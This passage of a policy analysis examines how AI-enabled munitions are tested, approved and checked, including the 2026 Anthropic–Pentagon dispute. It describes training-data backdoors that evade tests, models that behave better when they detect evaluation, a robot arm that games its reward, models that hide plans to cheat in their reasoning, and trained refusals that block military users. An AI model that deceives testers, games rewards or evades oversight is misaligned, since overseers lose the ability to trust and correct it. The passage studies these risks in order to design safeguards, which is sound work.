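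The Schiff bill comes closest to addressing this, because it would require a weapon to tell operators about the "quality and sufficiency" of its data while they use it. If the Pentagon took "quality" to include age, the officer would see when someone last observed the target. But the bill does not state that quality includes age, and it would not apply to a separate planning tool.

### No required search for hidden behaviour

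None of the three texts specifically requires anyone to search a model for a backdoor or a secret loyalty. The nearest requirement in all three is for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears when the parts of a system interact in ways its designers did not expect. For example, a drone swarm might start to circle one lorry because each drone is following the next. A backdoor is different because whoever planted it anticipated the behaviour and chose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

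Protection against tampering doesn't fill the gap either, because seals and signatures would preserve any backdoor already created by planted items in the training pictures. The red-team attacks in the Schiff bill might find the backdoor, since they would assess the weapon's "vulnerability to adversarial manipulation", but a team could satisfy that wording by testing only decoys and jamming.

Officials could still order a search for poisoned training data under the present rules. The directive requires testing against possible enemy actions, which could include poisoning the data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the 2026 defence act includes a framework for assessing AI models and security requirements for buying AI, and these could also lead to such checks. But reviewers who approve a weapon without one would not clearly be breaking the directive.

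The Coons–Reed bill requires testers to use "the best means and methods available" to check that software changes have not damaged critical safety features. Congress could require a search for hidden behaviour in the same terms and leave the choice of method to the testers. Naming a particular scanner in law could be a mistake because detection methods change quickly, and the Pentagon might have to keep using that scanner after attackers had learned to avoid it.

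A useful search would also depend on what reviewers can access. In the blind audits, the successful teams had the model's training data as well as its weights. The Schiff bill would require technologies and data sources that qualified Pentagon staff can audit, and the directive has similar wording. The Coons–Reed bill refers only to promoting "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. A supplier could argue that a technical briefing satisfies that requirement, and then withhold the training images.

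### Three-year approvals and monthly updates

A three-year approval could cover 36 new versions if the munition's maker updates the model every month. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that routine tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault during the approval is 1 − 0.98^36, or about 52%. This assumes that the faults are independent, and the maker might fix some of them later.

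The Coons–Reed bill requires updates made after the first operational tests to go through "appropriate" testing, as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. This rule is sound if the director has the staff to decide what testing is appropriate. If not, the office that wants the update may in practice make that decision.

Repeating the whole review every month would be no better. Senior officials would have to approve 36 versions of one munition, and would soon rush the approvals as tired officers rush target approvals. Delay can also be dangerous. If the enemy repaints its vehicles and an updated AI model takes six months to approve, troops will keep using one they know is failing.

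The Schiff bill's test of material change is a better starting point than a fixed period, but it depends on who decides what is material. An attacker would try to make a harmful update look minor. Changing a few weights might add a backdoor while barely changing the model's scores, so neither the size of the change nor the scores can show that the update is safe.

A workable rule could separate the parts of the weapon that change slowly from those that change often. Officials might approve the munition's time limits, safety monitor and operator interface for three years, as long as nobody alters them. They would approve the model only as the exact file that the testers examined, identified by its hash. A new version would need fresh tests, including another search for hidden behaviour, before it could be used in any munition. For the original search area, each update would require 12,000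 clean trials. A computer can run these on stored pictures in far less than a month, but the testers would have to keep adding new pictures as the battlefield changed.

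## Who has to be able to trust the check

Approving one exact model file might satisfy the officials who sign for it, but four other parties each worry about different failures and can examine different evidence. They are the officer who launches the munition, the company that made it, the legislature that paid for it and a foreign state that might be its target.

The Patriot missile defense system has failed in two opposite ways. In 1991, a software timing error kept a battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026). In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Soldiers under missile attack want proof that the weapon will fire, and pilots flying nearby want proof that it won't fire at them.

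| Who | The failure they fear | What they can usually inspect | What "validated" means to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The munition ignores a real radar or stops working in the middle of a mission | Trials and results in the field | It works when ordered to |
| Supplier | The army uses the model for something it can't do reliably | Training data, weights and its own tests, but seldom the missions | It works within stated limits |
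| Legislature | Unlawful attacks that nobody answers for | Reports and testimony, often with the details classified | The military followed the law and can show it |
| Foreign state | An attack on its own forces, by mistake or by design | Satellite images, wreckage and public statements | It can't do certain things, even if its owner wants it to |

More testing alone can't satisfy all four, because a munition that finds every radar vehicle helps its commander but harms the state that owns the radars.

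### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public about who decides what a model is fit for. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

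Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He wrote that Anthropic limited Claude's use because of what it knew about how its models behave and fail, not to second-guess the military's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

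The Pentagon held that contractors should not add limits beyond those set by law. Its AI strategy of January 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In a passage of the strategy quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon also argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and ordered the department to designate it a supply chain risk.

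Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the technical argument for the designation in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this, a commander could reasonably object, because an officer under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's approval.

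The two sides could have settled part of this argument by agreeing on realistic targeting tasks, with decoys and civilians, and measuring how often Claude made mistakes. But no test can establish who should decide which error rate is acceptable. "Any lawful use" doesn't answer the reliability objection, because a use can be lawful in principle even if the model does it badly. Outsiders also can't confirm that the model wasn't ready from Anthropic's belief alone.

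### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California held the supply chain risk designation unlawful. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. Anthropic also didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system.

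According to her order, Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter Claude or shut it down once the department has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case on a lack of trust in the company.

On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges reached the opposite result, upholding the department's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under a 2018 supply chain law. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared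 Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

These findings are easier to reconcile than the verdicts, because a supplier may have no access to a delivered model and still control the design of the next one. The fear about design is technically sound, since testers can easily miss hidden behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, but it applies to every supplier. Excluding a company that announces its restrictions doesn't protect the Pentagon from one that hides them. A right to inspect the training data might help with both kinds of company.

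The commander's worry remains even if the supplier is honest, because a planning tool that unexpectedly refuses to propose a search area still causes a wrong hold. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

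### A model with the wrong goal

CNAS thinks the dispute arose partly because the two sides disagreed about how to handle misalignment, which means that a model has goals its makers did not intend. Greater capability usually reduces the errors of a model that is merely unreliable, but if a targeting model has learned to aim at the wrong things, it may only become better at hitting them.

In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A planning tool rewarded for officers' approval could similarly learn to produce plans that only look good to them.

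Tests may not reveal the problem if a model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

A careless buyer can make cheating by AI models harder to detect. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a plan to cheat. If the Pentagon rejected every model that wrote such plans, developers would have a reason to train models not to write them. The models might still cheat, and the Pentagon would have lost a useful warning.

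Developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which also conflicts with military work. A planning tool must withhold secrets from users without clearance, help deceive the enemy and help plan attacks. Its developers have to teach it to do these things only with proper authority, which is harder than teaching it never to do them.

CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators and tries to get past the safeguards. It also calls for evaluators who work for neither the government nor the developer, and suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. That would give the legislature and the commander evidence that doesn't come from the supplier. The Pentagon would still have to measure how often the two models fail together.

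### Taking away the supplier's off switch

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's wording does not make clear whether a supplier could keep an off switch with the government's permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that a supplier could, because it requires prior approval for disabling the system as well as for modifying it.

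The clause makes sense as a defence against subversion. If the maker can reach every munition remotely, a foreign intelligence service that breaks into its network can disable them all on the day of a battle, or install a model with a backdoor. The clause forbids the ability itself, so a supplier could not comply by promising not to use it.

The clause would affect a hosted planning tool most, because whoever runs the computers can switch the tool off. The provider might have to install it on government machines instead. The clause would change less for a model like Claude, since Anthropic already had no access to the deployed versions. But a refusal that a supplier trained into its model could arguably count as an ability to prevent use, and the clause might then cover the kind of restriction that has been disputed in court.

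The clause also removes an outside party that could stop a faulty weapon. Suppose the munition's maker learns from another customer that the latest model mistakes a common type of ambulance for a radar vehicle. The army launches 40 munitions a day, and the fault causes one wrongful attack in every 200 launches. If the maker needs ten days to persuade the army to ground the munition, the army will launch 400 more, and we would expect two wrongful attacks. A maker with an off switch could prevent both. However, if the maker were mistaken about the fault, using the switch would stop 40 launches a day and leave enemy radars working.

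The maker could still warn the government. But the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. A warning alone does not violate those policies, but a maker that has followed the Anthropic case may be reluctant to press an objection.

One compromise would leave the switch with the government and give the supplier a guaranteed way to request its use. The supplier would report a dangerous fault to an office outside the units that fly the munition. That office would have 24 hours to ground the munition or record why it refused. In the ambulance example, the expected number of wrongful attacks during the delay would fall from 2 to 0.2. Neither the supplier nor someone who had broken into its network could ground the munitions alone.

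### When the user's own leaders are the attackers

A government office can't be relied on to stop subversion that the government's own leaders have ordered. Suppose a defence minister wants the planning tool to send munitions to areas where a political rival has support, and orders the office that approves models to sign an altered version. Signatures, attestation and the monitor would not catch the change, because they only compare the weapon with what the authorities approved.

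The minister could also leave the model alone and give an unlawful order. With older weapons, many people would have to carry it out, and soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are plainly illegal. A hundred aircraft need at least a hundred pilots. If one officer can launch a hundred autonomous munitions, the minister needs only one willing officer.

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", so an unlawful order would fall outside it. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But it doesn't assign anyone outside the executive to decide whether an objective is lawful, and it creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional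 rights as lip service.

Military lawyers and testers are well placed to notice an altered model, but the minister may be able to dismiss them. Judges are harder to remove, but courts work slowly and tend to defer to the government in wartime. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably be even less willing to interfere with a strike.

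A supplier could refuse to train the altered version, although the minister might find someone else to do it. Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto has some merit here, because voters can't remove a company's executives, who might themselves be subverting the model.

The model could be trained to refuse. For instance, a planning tool might decline to propose attacks on the country's own citizens, and nobody could threaten it with dismissal. But a mistaken refusal could get soldiers killed, and a government that holds the weights can try to retrain the model to comply. CNAS also counts inappropriate whistleblowing by models as a possible form of misalignment. A trained refusal is therefore most defensible when the developer makes it public, the military tests it in advance and the legislature knows about it.

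The legislature is probably the best place for a lasting check, at least where the minister doesn't control it. It can't act fast enough to approve individual strikes, but it could approve changes to a model. The munition might accept a new version only if both the military and an office that answers to the legislature had signed it. That office would examine the changes and the test results and automatically receive copies of the attack records, but it would have no say over targets.

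A minister would then have to corrupt two institutions to alter the model. But a single party may control both, and in many countries the legislature isn't independent. Requiring two signatures also wouldn't stop an unlawful order to use an unaltered model, though the attack records would make such an order harder to hide.

### Proving to another state what a model will do

A foreign government has little reason to trust any of these institutions, since all of them belong to the state it is worried about. Arms control has overcome such distrust before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, by measuring the different patterns of neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI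 has no equivalent measurement, because methods for examining a model's internals don't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

A state that wanted to be completely open would face other problems. If it handed over the weights of the munition's model, an enemy could use them to design camouflage that the model wouldn't recognise. If it showed inspectors a harmless model, they couldn't be sure that the munitions in its depots carried the same one. Even if the munitions did, an update could replace the model in minutes once the inspectors had left.

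Suppose a state has 1,000 munitions and has secretly put forbidden software on 50 of them. If inspectors examine 60 at random and can recognise the software, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 0.95^60, or 5%. That is a good result for the day of the inspection, but the state could change the software afterwards, and a file is much easier to replace overnight than a warhead. Inspection would work better for physical limits. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank, and a munition with fuel for only ten minutes can't search for forty, whatever its software.

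Shared logs would be more useful after an incident. The two states could exchange hashes of their attack records each day without revealing the records. If a munition later hit the wrong ship, its owner could hand over that day's records, and the other state could check them against the hash. A match wouldn't prove that the records were true or complete to begin with, so each side would want to compare them with its own radar data.

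There are also proposals to monitor computing power. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit suggested that specialised chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's account. Inspectors would also track chip sales to prevent a state from secretly collecting a large number. This could work for very large models, which need big data centres, but not for the munition's recognition model. Suppose training that model takes 10^19 arithmetic operations, and training a large language model takes 10^26. A chip that performs 3 × 10^14 operations a second would train the munition's model in about nine hours, but would need more than 10,000 years to train the language model.

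Inspecting chips or power bills cannot reveal what a model has learned. CNAS therefore suggests cryptographic records of training that would let a developer prove claims about its data without revealing the data. It thinks the United States could use them to reassure other countries. Such records would be useful for a planning tool, but a rival would worry most about undeclared models, which the records would not cover.

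### Statements and negotiations

When states can't verify limits, they can still use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Public statements about human control are a weak form of these. In the best-known American and Chinese statement, from November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't cover a munition that searches for radar vehicles, and neither government gave the other a way to check that it was keeping its word.

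The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced even less agreement. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. An expert group will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

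The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from around two o'clock on the last night that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still set a standard for its members, but it wouldn't bind two of the states whose weapons the others most want to check.

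## One attack checked from planning to review

Until states agree on binding limits, each army will choose which checks to build for its own munitions. A full set for the invented attack would have seven checks, the first before launch and the last after the strike. In this version, the munition has a radio link to an officer, a receiver for radar signals and a lidar that measures a vehicle's length. A monitor on a separate chip controls the circuit that arms the warhead, as in the Simplex design. The set of checks is also invented, but most of its parts resemble something engineers have built or tested.

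### Seven checks in order

| Check | What it reads | What it compares that with | If the check fails | If the radio link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area | The proposed square and the observations behind it | Age limits, the no-strike list and a limit on other vehicles | Nobody launches until someone has looked again | No effect, because this happens before launch |
| 2. Loaded model | The security chip's signed hash of the model | The current list of tested versions | The crew doesn't launch | No effect |
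| 3. Place and time | Position, clock and signed order | The square, the forty minutes and the no-strike list | The munition doesn't dive, and leaves when its time runs out | Still works, but no cancellation can arrive |
| 4. Second sensor | Radar signal and vehicle length | Known signals and a range of 11 to 13 metres | The munition keeps circling | Still works |
| 5. Human approval | The picture, the receiver's reading and a recent photograph | The order and the intelligence behind the square | The munition keeps circling | No approval, so no new attack |
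| 6. Final check | A last look at the vehicle and its surroundings | What the officer approved | The munition pulls up | Still works on board |
| 7. Record | Everything the other checks used | Pictures and reports from after the strike | The army grounds the model or corrects its databases | The record may be lost |

The check on the search area depends heavily on databases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction since replaced by a newer edition, told regional commanders to keep their no-strike lists in one national database. A division of the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for data on schools, religious sites and similar places. A single database gives everyone the same list, but also the same omissions, such as a missing school. Under the instruction, positively identifying the target is not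 mainly the job of the analyst who estimates civilian harm. That analyst therefore starts from someone else's identification, and an error in it makes the estimate wrong too.

For the second check, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the exact state of each system's model and tying the weapons review to that state. A munition with an unreviewed model would then stay on the ground even if the model came from the right maker.

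Limits on place and time are the easiest to build, and engineers have already flown a similar system. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a safety unit for test missiles that stores its boundaries as GPS coordinates. The unit issues a command to end the flight if the missile crosses a boundary or loses its GPS signal for too long. In September 2025, it flew on a crewed NASA aircraft and gave the right command in every test. One flight is little evidence of reliability, but the unit made its decisions without a person or a radio link, as the munition's monitor would have to.

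*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports more trials of a boundary, this time on drones controlled by language models. In 62 trials, a model ordered the drone out of its permitted area, and the software refused each time. By the 3/n rule, the software would let through fewer than about 5% of such orders. Only five of the refusals happened in flight on a real aircraft, and commands from other programs would have bypassed the check.

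The final check has very little time. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, call the point after which nobody can undo an attack the "execution moment". Armies repeat their legal tests until then. For a weapon that nobody can recall, the execution moment is the launch. The munition here can still pull up during most of its dive, so its execution moment comes later. If the dive takes ten seconds and the munition can't pull up in the last three, the final check has seven seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in those last three seconds, so it could enter the strike area too late for any check to stop the munition from hitting it.

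The record can prevent later mistakes. It should include refused attacks, because otherwise the army can't tell how many good attacks its checks are stopping. The munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit its record before impact. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone that transfers its records when it reconnects, but this works for an aircraft that returns. If jamming blocks the munition's transmission, the army could send another drone to photograph the site, and it should investigate the missing record as a separate failure.

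### When the link is lost

If the link is lost, the officer can't approve an attack and no one at headquarters can cancel it. The safest fallback is to make no new attacks. The munition keeps circling in case the link returns. If it doesn't, the munition flies to a place chosen before launch, keeping its warhead unarmed. Some of the drones in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* would land if they lost contact, which is easier for an aircraft that carries no explosives.

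Manufacturers also sell the opposite fallback, in which the drone continues its attack after losing communication. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian firm that promises its "Last Mile module" will still target precisely in that case. Ukrainian crews face constant Russian jamming, so a drone that aborted whenever it was jammed would be of little use to them.

The two fallbacks conflict less if a person has already chosen the target. If the officer approves one vehicle and the link drops two seconds later, a munition that completes the dive is carrying out a decision that a person made with the evidence in view, but one that switches to another vehicle is not. The army could make each approval valid for one vehicle and for sixty seconds, after which the munition needs a new approval. If the jamming starts before the officer approves a target, the munition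 does not attack.

This rule lets an enemy protect its radars by jamming the link, so some armies will reject it. An army that lets the munition attack without approval should at least shorten the search once the link is lost, for example from forty minutes to ten. If headquarters learns that refugees are entering the square, it can't recall a jammed munition, and only the time limit can still prevent an attack.

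### Four cases

The checks face four different problems:

- The model labels a lorry with a satellite dish as a radar vehicle.
- A real radar vehicle is parked 100 metres from a school that the database still lists as an empty barracks, because nobody has looked at the building for two years.
- The enemy has put out an inflatable radar vehicle of the right length.
- Someone has subverted the recognition model, either by swapping it after the tests or by planting a backdoor through its training data.

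| Does the check stop it? | Misidentified lorry | Outdated record | Decoy | Subverted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area | No | Yes, if it reads the date of the last observation | No | No |
| 2. Loaded model | No | No | No | Yes, if someone swapped the model |
| 3. Place and time | No | No | No | Only outside the approved place and time |
| 4. Second sensor | Usually | No | Yes, unless the decoy transmits | Usually, if the model picks a wrong vehicle |
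| 5. Human approval | Sometimes | Perhaps, with a recent photograph | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the model picks a wrong vehicle |
| 6. Final check | Rarely | Only if people are in view | Rarely | Rarely |
| 7. Record | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards, and perhaps after many attacks |

Some misidentified lorries still get through. One might be parked beside a real radar, so that the receiver attributes the radar's signal to the lorry. In the original square, the officer and the receiver together left 1.8 correct detections and 0.4 false ones. If the length check then rejects 90% of the remaining false detections and 1% of the correct ones, about 2% of those that pass are wrong. Over the town with 4,000 other vehicles, about 18% would be wrong after the same checks. Both figures assume that the checks fail independently, so the real shares would probably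 be higher. An officer may therefore prevent more mistakes by limiting the number of vehicles in the square than by looking at the picture.

The strike near the school gets through if the age limit on data is measured from the last database edit, or if it applies only to data about the target and not the buildings around it. Every later check would confirm a real radar vehicle in an approved place. The monitor's rule against striking within 200 metres of a protected site wouldn't block the strike, because the school isn't on the list of protected sites. An officer with that morning's photograph might notice a playground, but the final check won't detect the children if they are indoors.

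A decoy that also transmits a convincing radar signal will probably pass every check. Attacking it usually wastes one munition, but the attack can also kill people if the enemy has put the decoy near homes.

A model with a backdoor from its training data passes the second check because it is the model the army approved. If the backdoor makes it label a bus as a radar vehicle, the receiver handles the error like any other. But if the backdoor makes it overlook a real radar, none of the first six checks stops the error, because they only examine proposed attacks. The record could still reveal the backdoor if the receiver logged a signal from a spot where the model reported nothing, but not if the army keeps records only of its strikes.

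### Independent safeguards before a weapon arms

Weapons engineers have long worked with parts they can't fully trust. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington 2024), a US Army briefing, explains how they do this for fuzes, the devices that set off warheads. Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. Designs from the Second World War introduced the rule that a fuze must sense two independent physical conditions, called "environments", before it arms. The American standard now limits the chance of arming before launch to one in a million, and analysts look for any single fault that could cause a fuze to arm that early.

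Whether two safeguards are independent depends partly on how the information reaches the fuze. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) includes an invalid design in which the weapon's guidance processor signals to the fuze that a launch has occurred. The fuze has to sense the launch directly, because otherwise it depends on the processor being right. For the same reason, the munition's receiver should connect straight to the monitor, not through the computer that runs the recognition model.

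Redington also describes a useful shortcut. If nothing can happen unless a reliable safeguard permits it, analysts can assume that the software fails every time. They don't need to analyse the software, because the design is safe enough even then.

The same test for the munition assumes that its model labels every vehicle as a radar. The limits on place and time still hold. But a receiver that rejects 90% of other vehicles would let through 40 of the 400 in the square, and adding the length check would still leave four. To expect only one false detection in ten searches without relying on the model, the army would need sensors that wrongly accept no more than one vehicle in 4,000. A fuze has an easier task because it can sense a launch as a physical event, and a vehicle's military status can't be sensed that way. The munition's makers therefore don't have to trust the model at all to limit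 where and when the munition strikes, but they still need it to identify targets mostly correctly.

### Wrong releases and wrong holds

Stricter checks also stop more attacks that should go ahead. Suppose 40 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A check that stops 90% of attacks on wrong targets and 5% of attacks on right ones would let 4 wrong attacks through and hold back 48 right ones. If subversion reduced the share of wrong attacks it stops to 25%, 30 would get through.

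| | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Right attacks held |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 40 | 0 |
| Working check | 4 | 48 |
| Subverted check | 30 | 48 |
| Loosened check | 16 | 10 |
| Working check, with a second look at held targets | 6 | 8 |

The working check stops 84 attacks, and more than half of them should have gone ahead. The check will seem wrong most of the time to the units waiting for those strikes. After the subversion, holds fall from 84 to 58, and a commander who only counts holds may think the check has improved. Planted test targets would reveal the problem, since the check would now catch about 15 of 60 instead of 54.

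Commanders have a strong reason to loosen checks because the two kinds of error harm different people. If the check wrongly holds an attack on a radar, the radar may guide a missile at one of the army's own pilots that afternoon, and everyone in the unit will know. The people killed when the check wrongly releases an attack are usually civilians on the other side, and the commander may hear about them months later or never. In the table, the loosened check allows 38 more right attacks, which the unit's own reports would show immediately, and 12 more wrong ones.

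The American military has faced this pressure. It used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. Defense Daily reports that the value limited some commanders who wanted to carry out airstrikes, and that Lloyd Austin, a general who later became defense secretary, was known for giving them flexibility. US doctrine dropped the value in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that such values are critical because they force discussion of how much civilian harm is acceptable.

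Commanders are sometimes right to complain, however. Overestimating civilian harm restricts them without protecting anyone, according to another Defense Daily article. Underestimating it endangers civilians, so an army should measure both errors before it changes a limit.

The army can also reduce wrong holds without loosening the check, by having officers take a prompt second look at every held target. At half an hour each, 84 targets take 42 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for five officers. If the officers release 40 of the 48 right targets and mistakenly release 2 of the 36 wrong ones, the army ends up with 8 wrong holds and 6 wrong attacks. Both numbers are lower than with the loosened check. The second look only works if the officers have new evidence, and some targets will have moved by the time they finish.

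### Assurance cases

Someone still has to decide whether all these checks together are good enough. Engineers often set out the reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. A widely used standard requires the argument to show that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment", according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). A very short case for the munition might be:

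- Claim: in squares with at most 400 other vehicles, this version of the munition attacks a wrong vehicle in fewer than one search in ten.
- Argument: the model makes few false detections, the second sensor and the officer reject most of them, and they seldom make the same mistake.
- Evidence: trials of the model, the sensor and the officers, a measurement of how often they fail together, and the hash of the tested model.

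The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases in its testing guidebook, and tells writers to list "defeaters", reasons why the claim might be false, and answer each one. The lorry parked beside a real radar is a defeater here. The testers could answer it by measuring how precisely the receiver locates a signal, or the army could narrow the claim to exclude such situations. Listing defeaters is the most valuable part of the method, because successful tests give nobody a reason to consider the lorry.

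*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim name the model version, the operating conditions and who has authority over the system. It also warns against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failures. If the model and the officers were tested on the same mislabelled photographs, their results are weaker evidence than results from two independent trials would be.

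Frequent updates make the assurance case hard to maintain. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and AI undermines all three assumptions. An AI tool may even select or summarise the evidence. The case should therefore list the events that would invalidate each part of it. Retraining the munition's model would invalidate the recognition trials but not the mathematical proof that the monitor enforces the boundary, as long as the maker keeps the model's code separate from the monitor's. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends this separation, which it calls code isolation, partly because it reduces the testing that each update needs.

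An assurance case can also be persuasive but wrong, particularly if the supplier writes it. The guidebook concedes that it can be hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The review boards for American fuzes are a good model for reading such cases critically. Redington says they insist on knowing in detail how a fuze works, with "no secret sauce". A supplier who refused to show reviewers the munition's training data could not meet that standard.

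### Individual fighters in a town

Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Iraq drew wide condemnation for firing inaccurate Scud missiles at Israeli cities during the Gulf War, but such a missile might pass a legal review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. The munition's assurance case likewise covers only radar vehicles in a thinly populated square. Suppose the army now wants the munition to find individual fighters in a town.

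An American targeting manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists gives a mobile radar as an example of an "equipment" target and the chief accountant of a terrorist group as an example of an "individual" one. A radar's appearance and signal come from its function, whereas an accountant looks like anyone else.

The security chip could still confirm which model the munition carries, and the monitor could still enforce the square, the time limit and the need for a valid order. But the rule against diving when a person or house is within 200 metres would now stop every attack, so the army would have to weaken or drop it.

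The check on the search area would lose most of its value. Someone can confirm that a building was a barracks last week, but an observation of where a man was standing is out of date within minutes. Limiting the number of bystanders also isn't possible in a town. If the square contains 50 fighters and 20,000 other people, and the model is as accurate as it was with vehicles, we would expect about 48 correct detections and 200 false ones. The model would probably be less accurate than that, because no visible feature reliably distinguishes fighters from other people. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his shop.

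The second sensor would have nothing to compare its reading with, because fighters have no standard length and give off no signal of their own. A receiver could identify a phone, but not who is holding it or whether that person is a lawful target.

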